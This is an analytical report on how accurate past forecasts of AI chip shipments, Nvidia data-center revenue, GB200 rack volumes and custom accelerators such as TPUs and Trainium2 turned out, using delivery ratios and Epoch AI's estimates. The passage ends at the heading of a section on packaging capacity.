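# How accurate past forecasts of AI chip supply and data-center construction have been

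## What was being forecast, and how is delivered supply measured?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, but Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, chip companies, banks, market researchers, energy agencies and AI researchers have published forecasts of how many accelerators the industry would make and how much data-center power it would build to run them. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

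Many of those forecasts were for dates that have now passed, so they can be checked. This is harder than comparing two numbers, because forecasters counted different things at different points of production and nobody publishes a full count of the chips that companies have sold.

### From wafer to running service

An accelerator starts as a logic die, the part that does the calculating. A chip factory prints many copies of the die on one silicon wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Memory companies such as Micron separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. TSMC then joins the dies and memory stacks into one package with a process called CoWoS, which can't begin until the memory is available. Epoch AI estimates that logic die production takes place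 roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging roughly 8 weeks before.

These gaps affect any comparison by calendar year. Accelerators shipped in 2025 used logic wafers from about September 2024 through August 2025, so a forecast of "2025 wafers" and a forecast of "2025 chips" cover different production.

A forecast of packaging or memory was close to a forecast of accelerators, but a forecast of advanced wafers gave little information about them. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and ordinary computers take much of the rest of the logic.

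The finished package next goes into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, and Nvidia can book its revenue when such a company takes delivery, before any data center has the machine. Most forecasts of "shipments" or "sales" apply at this point. The unit of count also varies. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that took over in 2025, contains two dies, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has counted each die as a GPU, so his figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs is 3 million by the usual count.

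Data-center forecasts are mostly given in gigawatts, but a figure in gigawatts can mean at least three things, depending on which equipment it counts. The H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts by itself. Conversion factors in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) put the figure at 1,275 watts with the chip's share of the server, and about 1,450 with networking and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses multiply that total by between 1.1 and 1.7, which gives 1.6 to 2.5 kilowatts at the building's grid connection. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but did not make clear what that figure covered. It corresponds to about 1.7 million H100s' worth of computing power if it covers only computing equipment, as Epoch AI thinks likely, and just over 1 million if it covers the whole facility.

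Energy agencies often forecast how much electricity data centers will use in a year, measured in terawatt-hours. One gigawatt of capacity running at full power for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Real sites use less, so an agency can forecast construction correctly and still get electricity use wrong.

| What forecasters count | What one must also know to turn it into running computing power |
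|---|---|
| Logic wafers | The share that goes to AI chips, dies per wafer, the fraction that work |
| HBM, in dollars or gigabytes | Price per gigabyte, gigabytes per accelerator |
| CoWoS capacity, in wafers per month | How fast the rate rose during the year, packages per wafer |
| Accelerators sold, in units or revenue | Prices, the mix of models, time to install |
| Data-center capacity, in gigawatts | Which power figure it is, how efficient the chips are, how full the building is |
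| Electricity use, in terawatt-hours | How hard the equipment works, and how much of it does AI |

### Outcomes, capacities, targets and newer forecasts

People cite four kinds of numbers when arguing about whether a forecast was right, but only a delivered outcome can settle the question. For example, Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its close relative the H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Disclosures still need careful reading. Amazon stated in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which might mean delivered or operating, and the figure was for early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses it as the best central figure for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. Where a company discloses nothing, the outcome itself has to be estimated.

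A capacity figure describes what a factory or building could do at a given moment. Packaging capacity is commonly misread because analysts quote the monthly rate that TSMC reached at the end of a year. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI uses benchmarks of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month, which would be 780,000 to 900,000 over a full year. But capacity rose throughout 2025, and chips shipped in December had been packaged in October, so the supply available for chips shipped that year was about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Treating the year-end rate as the rate for the whole year therefore overstates supply by about 40%.

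Suppliers' targets differ from analysts' forecasts because suppliers have commercial reasons to announce them. Intel aimed to sell $500 million of its Gaudi accelerators in 2024 and fell short. Late that year it projected 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, worth around $3 billion. It appears not to have reported Gaudi revenue separately since, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, so Epoch AI doubts that it met that target. This is evidence about Intel's sales, but only weak evidence about how well analysts forecast the industry, unless they used Intel's target in their own forecasts.

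The remaining sort is the revised forecast, which causes the most trouble because a revision is easily mistaken for proof that the earlier forecast was wrong. Suppose an analyst wrote in 2023 that the industry would ship 10 million accelerators in 2027, and in 2025 raised the number to 15 million. The revision shows that the analyst changed their mind, not that the 2023 forecast was a third too low. The newer number rests on more information and is probably the better guess, but if the industry ships 9 million in 2027, the old forecast will have been nearly right and the revision will have made it less accurate.

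Some trackers separate these categories in their data. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of AI hardware, divides Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced. It uses the final 2025 counts, rather than its mid-2025 projection, to calculate yearly changes in how often research papers cite each chip.

### The delivery ratio

The simplest measure of a forecast's error is the delivery ratio, which is the delivered amount divided by the forecast amount. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, and a ratio below 1 means it was too high. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are errors of the same size in opposite directions.

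The delivery ratio can be misleading when comparing forecasts that look different distances ahead. Suppose an industry ships 1 million accelerators in 2023, 3 million in 2024 and 9 million in 2025. At the start of 2024, analyst A expects shipments to double every year and forecasts 4 million for 2025, so the delivery ratio is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. A year later, analyst B knows that 3 million shipped in 2024, also expects a doubling, and forecasts 6 million, for a ratio of 1.5. A's ratio is much worse, although both analysts made the same mistake of expecting shipments to double each year when they tripled. Converting the ratios to annual terms corrects for this. A's forecast covered two years, and the square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so both analysts were off by a factor of 1.5 per year.

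Analyst C foresees the tripling but believes that only 600,000 chips shipped in 2023, and so forecasts 5.4 million for 2025. C's ratio is 1.67, worse than B's, with no error in growth at all. The general relation is

delivery ratio = (actual starting level ÷ assumed starting level) × (actual yearly growth factor ÷ forecast yearly growth factor)ⁿ

where n is the number of years ahead. The difference is important for anyone extending such forecasts to 2030. Over five years A's kind of error compounds to a factor of 7.6, while C's stays at 1.67. C's mistake is also a realistic one, given how little companies disclose about what they have already shipped.

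Forecasts of the running total of chips sold look more accurate than forecasts of one year's sales, even when the same person makes both on the same day. In the same example, B expected a total of 10 million chips by the end of 2025, and the industry delivered 13 million. The ratio of delivered to forecast chips is 1.3 for the total and 1.5 for the year, because 4 million of the chips had already shipped when B made the forecast.

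### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Epoch AI's data on chip sales is the fullest public estimate of delivered accelerators. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports each quarter, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip, which it takes from press reports and analysts.

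The weakest part of this method is the assumed price per chip. The method puts Hopper revenue at roughly $126 billion through October 2025, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Compared with the figures Huang disclosed, Epoch AI's estimate was higher for H100s and H200s (4.3 million against 4 million) and about 15% lower for Blackwells (2.54 million against 3 million).

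The match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's disclosed number is not an independent test of the method. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a code correction in January 2026 pushed the estimate above Nvidia's number, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the estimate back down. This was a sensible use of the disclosure, but the 15% gap on Blackwell gives a fairer idea of the error to expect for Nvidia, the best-documented AI chip company.

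Epoch AI uses different methods for other chip designers. Google does not publish TPU counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from the AI revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies TPUs to Google. It estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of that revenue in 2025, and it estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It does a similar calculation for AMD, which has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, reports the number of chips it sells. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts.

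These chips differ so much in power that simply adding up the counts would make little sense. Epoch AI converts each model to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e and the newest TPU is about 2.3. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, is about 0.15, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A forecast of "a million Nvidia GPUs" could therefore mean 150,000 H100e if the chips are H20s, or 2.5 million if they are Blackwells in Nvidia's large server racks.

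Unit shipments and computing power can also grow at different rates within a single product line. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. An analyst who forecast the unit count perfectly but assumed an unchanged mix of chips would have substantially underestimated the computing power.

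H100e measures chips' specifications, which they rarely reach in use. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) defined the unit by 16-bit operations, so older figures are not always comparable to newer ones, though the old and new definitions give the same ratio for most chips. Running a trained model also depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, so inference capacity can grow faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with only 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power.

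### Chips sold and chips running

Forecasts can be compared with the total of about 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025. This figure counts chips delivered; the number running is less certain. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, the installed total at the end of 2025 equals the total sold three months earlier, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the installed total was about 12 million.

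A delay of a few months makes such a large difference because cumulative sales tripled during 2025. At that pace they grow by about a third every quarter, so recent deliveries make up a large share of all chips ever sold. Confusing chips sold with chips running can therefore make an accurate forecast look wrong. If someone had correctly forecast that 12 million H100e would be running at the end of 2025, comparing that forecast with the 20 million sold would give a delivery ratio of 1.67 and make it look much too pessimistic.

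There is little evidence on how long the delay really is. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that hardware took about three months to install before it earned money, and by late 2025 had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave counts from when it receives the machines, which can be some time after Nvidia has booked the sale to a server maker. Epoch AI uses a range of half a quarter to two quarters for the delay. The delay also varies over time. In early 2025, many of Nvidia's new Blackwell racks reportedly sat for months after delivery because of overheating.

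Applying the same delay to every chip can also give the wrong count of running chips. Suppose that cumulative sales rose from 100 to 300 chips over the past year, and that two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage while the rest start work at once. The number running is then a third of 300 plus two-thirds of 100, or about 167. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip gives 100. So if delays vary widely, the 12 million figure may be too low, even if the typical chip waits about two quarters.

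### How firm the yardstick is

Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. A delivery ratio of 1.3 for a single chip model in a single quarter could therefore reflect an error in the forecast or in the estimate of actual deliveries. The world total should be more reliable than the estimates for individual chips, because some errors cancel and Nvidia, the best-documented seller, accounts for over 60% of it. The count also has smaller limitations, since it leaves out designers that probably hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power and does not subtract retired chips.

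Epoch AI's estimates of delivered supply have already changed. When it first published the data, on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the total was more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia had then reported revenue only through October, so much of the later rise to 20 million is probably an extra quarter of sales. But Epoch AI also corrected earlier figures. Later in January it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% while changing the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google switched to newer models sooner. In March, after Amazon's disclosure, it cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, although a note in the January data had said it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. That correction removed around 0.7 million H100e, under 4% of the world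 total, but it changed the chip count used to grade forecasts for Amazon by a factor of 1.8.

The last difficulty is circularity, because the firms that forecast chip supply often also produce the estimates later used to measure it. If a bank predicts 500,000 chips and nobody discloses the true number, the bank's own later estimate may be used as the actual figure, making the forecast look accurate even if it was wrong. Epoch AI avoided one case of this by leaving Trainium3 out of its totals, since the most useful number available was a Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025.

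Estimates of Huawei's Ascend accelerator supply for 2025 vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may count only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. A forecast of 400,000 would therefore be half of Epoch AI's figure but double the Commerce Department's. The disagreement has little effect on the world total, because Huawei's chips add only about 530,000 H100e to a year in which the industry sold more than 10 million. Uncertainty about the delivered figure matters more for packaging, because TSMC does not disclose its capacity and the usual benchmarks come from outside analysts, including TrendForce, a market-research firm that also publishes forecasts.

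## How close were forecasts of accelerator shipments and sales?

Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from $15.0 billion in its fiscal year 2023 to $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI's compilation of the company's results. These years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024. Hardly anyone seems to have expected this much growth before it began. Joshi wrote in *Data-Center AI Chips Charm Wall Street*, an article for the research firm TechInsights, that sales in 2023 "surpassed even the wildest forecasts made in 2022". Forecasts were more accurate from 2023 onward, though how much more depends on what they counted.

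### H100 output in 2023 and 2024

In August 2023 the Financial Times, citing people close to Nvidia and its suppliers, reported that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s that year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023*). It also reported that Nvidia planned to at least triple output, from about 500,000 in 2023 to between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024*). These figures were closer to a leaked production plan than to an independent forecast.

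Nvidia shipped far more than forecast. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* by Epoch AI gives quarterly estimates that add up to about 890,000 H100s in 2023 and 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024, excluding the versions for China. The delivery ratio is therefore 1.6 for 2023 and between 1.3 and 1.8 for 2024. The 2023 ratio understates the error, because half the year was already over when the forecast was made. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 207,000 H100s by the end of June, so the Financial Times' sources were in effect expecting 343,000 more by the end of the year. Nvidia shipped about 680,000 in those six months, twice as many as the sources expected.

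The planned growth, however, was about right. Nvidia's sources spoke of tripling or quadrupling output, and on Epoch AI's figures it tripled. The 2024 forecast was too low because it started from a 2023 figure that was too low. Tripling the true 2023 total would have given almost exactly the 2024 total.

This conclusion depends on Epoch AI's estimates, but Nvidia's disclosure supports it. Jensen Huang put Hopper shipments outside China at 4 million through October 2025. If Nvidia had shipped only 550,000 in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, it would have needed to ship another 1.4 million in the first ten months of 2025, while Blackwell was replacing Hopper. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped half that many in those months.

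Other trackers disagreed at the time about how many H100s Nvidia was selling. The research firm Omdia counted 300,000 in the second quarter of 2023, twice Epoch AI's later figure. Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia H100 Q2 2023 Sales Exceeded 900 Tons GPUs Sold, Claims Report* gave an expected total of 1.2 million for the year, four times that quarter's count. For the August-to-October quarter, Omdia counted nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Of the forecasts for 2023 available in the second half of that year, one proved about 40% too low and another about a third too high.

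### Revenue

Revenue forecasts are easier to check because Nvidia publishes its results. In August 2023, Wallstreetcn's *AI market is on fire?* (2023) reported that some analysts expected data-center and AI chip revenue of $75 billion to $90 billion for 2024, and called those forecasts optimistic. Nvidia reported $115.3 billion for fiscal 2025, a delivery ratio of 1.3 to 1.5. A forecast made after that fiscal year had begun was closer. Morningstar's *No sign of AI slowdown for Nvidia* predicted $111 billion, 4% below the result.

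Forecasts for the following year repeated the pattern. Finabase's *$NVDA 200 Billion in data center next year* reported that Wall Street's consensus during 2024 for Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue was $140 billion, while John Vinh of the investment bank KeyBanc thought demand could support more than $200 billion. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, used a projection of $173 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $131.4 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 and $75.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. If revenue in the quarter between them fell between the earlier quarterly average and the later figure, the fiscal 2026 total was between $175 billion and $207 billion. On that assumption, the consensus was too low by a factor of 1.25 to 1.5, and Vinh's figure was close.

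Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews old forecasts on file at the research firm Creative Strategies. In March 2023, one forecaster expected developers to build 40 to 60 large models over the next 12 to 24 months, adding $10 billion to $15 billion to the GPU market. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware grew by almost $28 billion in the first year alone.

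Another model, from June 2023, estimated the market for AI computing chips at roughly $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027. Bajarin compares this with Nvidia's data-center revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter, February to April 2026, which is 60% of the model's estimate for all of 2027. Bajarin acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. The model covered only chips, while Nvidia's data-center revenue also includes complete systems and networking equipment.

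Nvidia's "compute" revenue gives a fairer comparison because it leaves out networking, although it still includes some server parts and a little software. It was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024. Epoch AI's estimates of what Google paid for TPUs add about $3 billion, which puts the 2023 market at about $42 billion, so the model's starting point of $43 billion was almost exactly right. But its growth rate was too low. Going from $43 billion to $125 billion in four years takes growth of 31% a year, which implies about $73 billion for 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue was $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, and at that pace would be $148 billion for the year. Nvidia alone had passed the 2027 forecast for the entire market about two years early. The delivery ratio for 2025 is at least 2, or 1.4 per year of the forecast.

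The Financial Times' sources had the growth right but the starting level wrong. The model had the starting level right but the growth rate wrong, an error that compounds with every further year. Bajarin now expects the accelerator market to reach $720 billion in 2027 (another passage in the same article gives $770 billion), but that is only a newer forecast, so it can't show whether the earlier ones were accurate.

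Even the model's good start depends on what counts as an AI chip. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* estimated the 2023 market at $17.7 billion, with 65% going to Nvidia. But TechInsights data in a report on Longport, a financial news service, put Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue that year at $36.2 billion. Against the $17.7 billion figure, the June 2023 model would look too high by more than a factor of two from the start.

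### The GB200 racks

The best-known forecast that proved too high was for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Nvidia CPUs work as one machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*, unnamed analysts cut their forecast for 2025 shipments in January of that year, from 50,000–80,000 racks to 25,000–35,000. The same numbers appear in a note that Ming-Chi Kuo of the brokerage Tianfeng Securities published on 13 January. But Kuo was comparing a new estimate with the market's most optimistic expectations in 2024, according to both Wallstreetcn's *GB200 NVL72 mass production visibility is low, beware of NVIDIA short-term risks* (2025) and the Taiwanese news site cnyes. Some forecasters had never expected close to 50,000 racks. The bank HSBC, for example, lowered its figure from 35,000 to 30,000,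 according to Saleem's *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA's GB200*.

Some of the high numbers also counted smaller racks. In 2024 Nvidia planned to sell a half-size version, the NVL36, with 36 GPUs. According to TweakTown, Morgan Stanley estimated 60,000 to 70,000 units for 2025 if the NVL36 sold best. TechPowerUp reported that TrendForce forecast 60,000 NVL36 racks containing 2.1 to 2.2 million GPUs. That many GPUs would fill 30,000 full-size racks. Nvidia and its customers then favored the full-size rack, so a reader comparing rack counts could mistake the switch for a collapse in demand.

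TrendForce's *GB200 AI Servers Generate USD 210 Billion Annual Revenue* (2024) shows how a revenue forecast can grow as news sites repeat it. The $210 billion figure is the highest rack count, 70,000, multiplied by the highest price, $3 million. The lowest count and price in the same report give $120 billion.

But the start of mass production did slip, according to Kuo, from September 2024 to December, then to the first quarter of 2025 and then to the second. He argued that Nvidia had allowed too little time to develop such a complicated machine. The earliest racks overheated and had faulty connections between chips, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta reportedly reduced their orders, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025). Manufacturers shipped about 1,000 racks in the first quarter and 1,500 in April, according to TweakTown's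 *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments*. Morgan Stanley estimated that they were making about 5,500 a month by November, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025).

No company has disclosed how many NVL72 racks shipped in 2025. Kao, Shih and Yen (2026) estimated about 29,000 in Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026*, but cautioned that customers probably received fewer, because the count includes trays of computing hardware that still needed to go into racks. KGI, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated 25,000 in *Robust training & agentic AI demand* (2026). Morgan Stanley's count, and probably KGI's, includes the GB300, an upgraded version that arrived during the year. Deliveries were between 30% and 60% of the most optimistic forecasts. Kuo's January range was about right. Morgan Stanley cut its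 forecast too far in early 2025, from 30,000–35,000 racks to 20,000–25,000, because Microsoft's spending growth was slowing, according to a machine-translated report on SemiWiki. Kuo was too pessimistic about the GB300, expecting no mass shipments before 2026, when its chip made up about two-thirds of Nvidia's Blackwell sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Did other Blackwell products fill the gap?

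Blackwell chips also go into ordinary eight-GPU servers, which don't need the rack or its liquid cooling. In 2024 TrendForce expected Nvidia to ship its HGX servers, GB200 racks and modular MGX servers in a ratio of 5:4:1, so racks were only part of the expected Blackwell business. TrendForce's *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* reported that chip production was going largely to plan while the racks were late.

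According to Huang's disclosure, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by the end of October 2025. The racks completed in all of 2025 held at most about 2.1 million. Even if all of those had shipped by October, another 900,000 must have gone into different systems or been waiting for assembly. About 40% of the year's racks were probably completed in the last two months, so the number of GPUs outside completed racks at the end of October was probably closer to 1.7 million. Epoch AI considers the NVL72 rack by far the most popular way of buying Blackwell, so a good part of these GPUs were probably waiting for assembly.

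If shipments continued at October's pace, Nvidia shipped roughly 3.5 million Blackwell GPUs in all forms in 2025. That is well above the 1.8 to 2.5 million that the racks in Kuo's forecast would have used. The optimistic range of 50,000 to 80,000 full-size racks would have used 3.6 to 5.8 million, so the estimated total is slightly below the low end and far below the high end. Other Blackwell products therefore made up much of the shortfall in racks, but not enough to reach the middle of the optimistic range.

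Nvidia's revenue nevertheless beat the 2024 consensus by at least 25%. The company sold around 700,000 more H100s and H200s in 2025, and it earned more from each Blackwell than from the chips Blackwell replaced. A product delay doesn't reduce total sales if factory capacity and customers' spending can shift to other products.

TrendForce made a similar revision in April 2026. *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) cut the expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, from 29% to 22%. TrendForce cited the time needed to approve a new kind of memory, a change of networking hardware, higher power use and more difficult cooling. It also cut the share of older Hopper chips from 10% to 7% because of uncertainty over exports to China. But it raised Blackwell's share from 61% to 71%, and lowered expected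 growth in total shipments only from 26.8% to about 26%.

If Nvidia's 2025 shipments are set to 100, the old forecast for 2026 was 37 for Rubin, 77 for Blackwell and 13 for Hopper, and the new one was 28, 89 and 9. The revision cut expected Rubin shipments by about a quarter but total shipments by less than 1%. It cut expected revenue by more, 5% or 6%, if a Rubin system costs about twice as much as a GB300, as TrendForce later estimated. These are all forecasts, and KGI expected only the first 5,000 to 10,000 Rubin racks in the last quarter of 2026.

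### AMD and custom chips

One company's shipments can also replace another's. In 2024 Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that AMD had reduced its 2025 packaging order at TSMC because demand for its MI325 chip was uncertain, and that Nvidia immediately took the freed capacity (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From "Thermal Issues"*). This fits Epoch AI's estimate that AMD shipped about 310,000 accelerators in the first three quarters of 2025, almost the same number as in the same period of 2024. A forecast of strong growth in AMD's shipments would have been wrong, even though the packaging capacity AMD gave up was still used for Nvidia's chips.

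The same Morgan Stanley note's forecast for Amazon's Trainium2 was far too low. The analysts inferred 200,000 chips in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025 from packaging orders placed by Marvell, a chip company that worked on Trainium2. Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million in total, a delivery ratio of 2.3. The forecast may have missed chips that Amazon obtained through other suppliers, which is a risk whenever an analyst infers a total from one supplier's orders.

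There are more forecast revisions than actual results for Google's TPU. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) substantially revised expected 2026 volumes of custom chips, mainly because of the TPU. TrendForce expected TPU volume to grow by nearly 80% in 2026, according to EMSNow. Broadcom, Google's supplier, reported $10.8 billion in AI chip revenue for one quarter of fiscal 2026, which Bajarin compares with an old forecast of about $14 billion for all of fiscal 2025. The comparison shows how fast Broadcom has grown, but a 2026 result can't be used to check a forecast for 2025.

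### Forecasts against results

The table includes three forecasts discussed further below: one for Blackwell's first quarter on sale, one for the number of GPUs Nvidia would sell in 2025, and one for AI servers. "Disclosed" means the company reported the outcome, and "estimated" means an outside analyst worked it out.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Amount forecast | Amount delivered | Delivery ratio |
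|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, Financial Times' sources | Aug 2023 | 2023 | 550,000 | 890,000, estimated | 1.6 |
| H100s, Financial Times' sources | Aug 2023 | 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.67 million, estimated | 1.3–1.8 |
| AI computing chips, model cited by Bajarin | June 2023 | 2023 | $43 billion | $42 billion, mostly disclosed | 1.0 |
| AI servers, TrendForce | 2023 | 2023 | 40% growth | 34.5% growth, estimated by TrendForce | 0.96 |
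| Nvidia data-center revenue, optimistic analysts | Aug 2023 | 2024 | $75–90 billion | $115.3 billion, disclosed | 1.3–1.5 |
| Nvidia data-center revenue, Morningstar | 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | $111 billion | $115.3 billion, disclosed | 1.04 |
| Nvidia data-center revenue, consensus | 2024 | 2025 | $140 billion | $175–207 billion, partly disclosed | 1.25–1.5 |
| Nvidia data-center revenue, KeyBanc | 2024 | 2025 | Over $200 billion | $175–207 billion, partly disclosed | About 0.9–1.0 |
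| Blackwell GPUs, Morgan Stanley | 2024 | Q4 2024 | 450,000 | 200,000–300,000, estimated | 0.4–0.7 |
| Nvidia GPUs, LessWrong compilation | 2024 | 2025 | 6.5–7 million | About 4.7 million, estimated | 0.7 |
| GB200 racks, peak optimism | 2024 | 2025 | 50,000–80,000 | 25,000–29,000, estimated | 0.3–0.6 |
| GB200 racks, Kuo | Jan 2025 | 2025 | 25,000–35,000 | 25,000–29,000, estimated | 0.7–1.2 |
| Trainium2 chips, Morgan Stanley | 2024 | 2024–2025 | 600,000 | 1.4 million, disclosed | 2.3 |

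### Errors in units, price and computing power

Most of the revenue forecasts in the table were too low, while several of the unit forecasts for 2025 were too high. This is possible because revenue also depends on the price of each chip.

Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to produce 450,000 Blackwell chips, worth more than $10 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2024, their first quarter on sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4*. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. The revenue forecast was close because Morgan Stanley overestimated the number of chips and underestimated their price. Its forecast implies about $22,000 per chip, while Epoch AI uses $37,000. At that higher price, $11 billion would buy about 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI counts 200,000 for the calendar quarter.

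The LessWrong compilation made the same two errors for all of 2025. It combined $173 billion of revenue with 6.5 to 7 million GPUs, including 5 million Blackwells. The revenue figure was right or somewhat low, but the GPU count was too high. Nvidia sold about 4.7 million GPUs that year, of which roughly 3.5 million were Blackwells and the rest were Hoppers, including 530,000 of the weakened H20s. Revenue per GPU, including networking, was therefore about $40,000, rather than the $26,000 that the compilation's figures imply.

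At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the forecast 5 million Blackwells and 2 million Hoppers would have supplied computing power equal to about 14.6 million H100s (H100e), but Nvidia delivered about 9.6 million H100e. The forecast was accurate in dollars but about 50% too high in computing power. A company can therefore beat its revenue forecast without supplying more computing power than forecasters expected.

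Broad unit counts, by contrast, can hide a boom. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* was slightly too high. At the end of that year, TrendForce (2023) put growth at 34.5%. Nvidia's data-center revenue tripled over about the same period, because the total included many cheap chips and the mix shifted toward expensive ones. TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*, about three times Epoch AI's count of A100s, H100s and their Chinese versions. TechInsights' total grew by 42%, while on its figures Nvidia's revenue from these chips more than tripled, so average revenue per GPU more than doubled.

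That rise came from new models, since the price of any one model tended to fall. Epoch AI assumes that the average H100 or H200 sold for about $31,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A Blackwell costs more than either but has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the price per unit of computing power fell by about half between the generations. An analyst who assumed stable prices per chip would have underestimated revenue, and one who assumed stable prices per unit of computing power would have underestimated how much computing power buyers got for that money.

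Forecasts of computing power can be far off if they misjudge the mix of chips, as Google's TPUs show. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.1 million in the first three quarters of 2025, so the quarterly rate rose by roughly 25%. Between the two periods, the average TPU went from 0.33 to 0.9 H100e as newer models replaced the small, cheap v5e. Quarterly deliveries of computing power therefore grew 3.4-fold. A forecast based on the 2024 mix of models would have been too low by a factor of 2.7, even with the right number of TPUs.

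Forecasts for 2027 now depend mainly on price. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) projects that the value of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks will grow by 214% that year while the number of racks grows by a little over 50%, which means the price of each rack would roughly double. If Nvidia ships as many racks as TrendForce expects but charges GB300 prices for them, the revenue forecast will be about twice the actual figure.

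## How close were forecasts of advanced packaging capacity?

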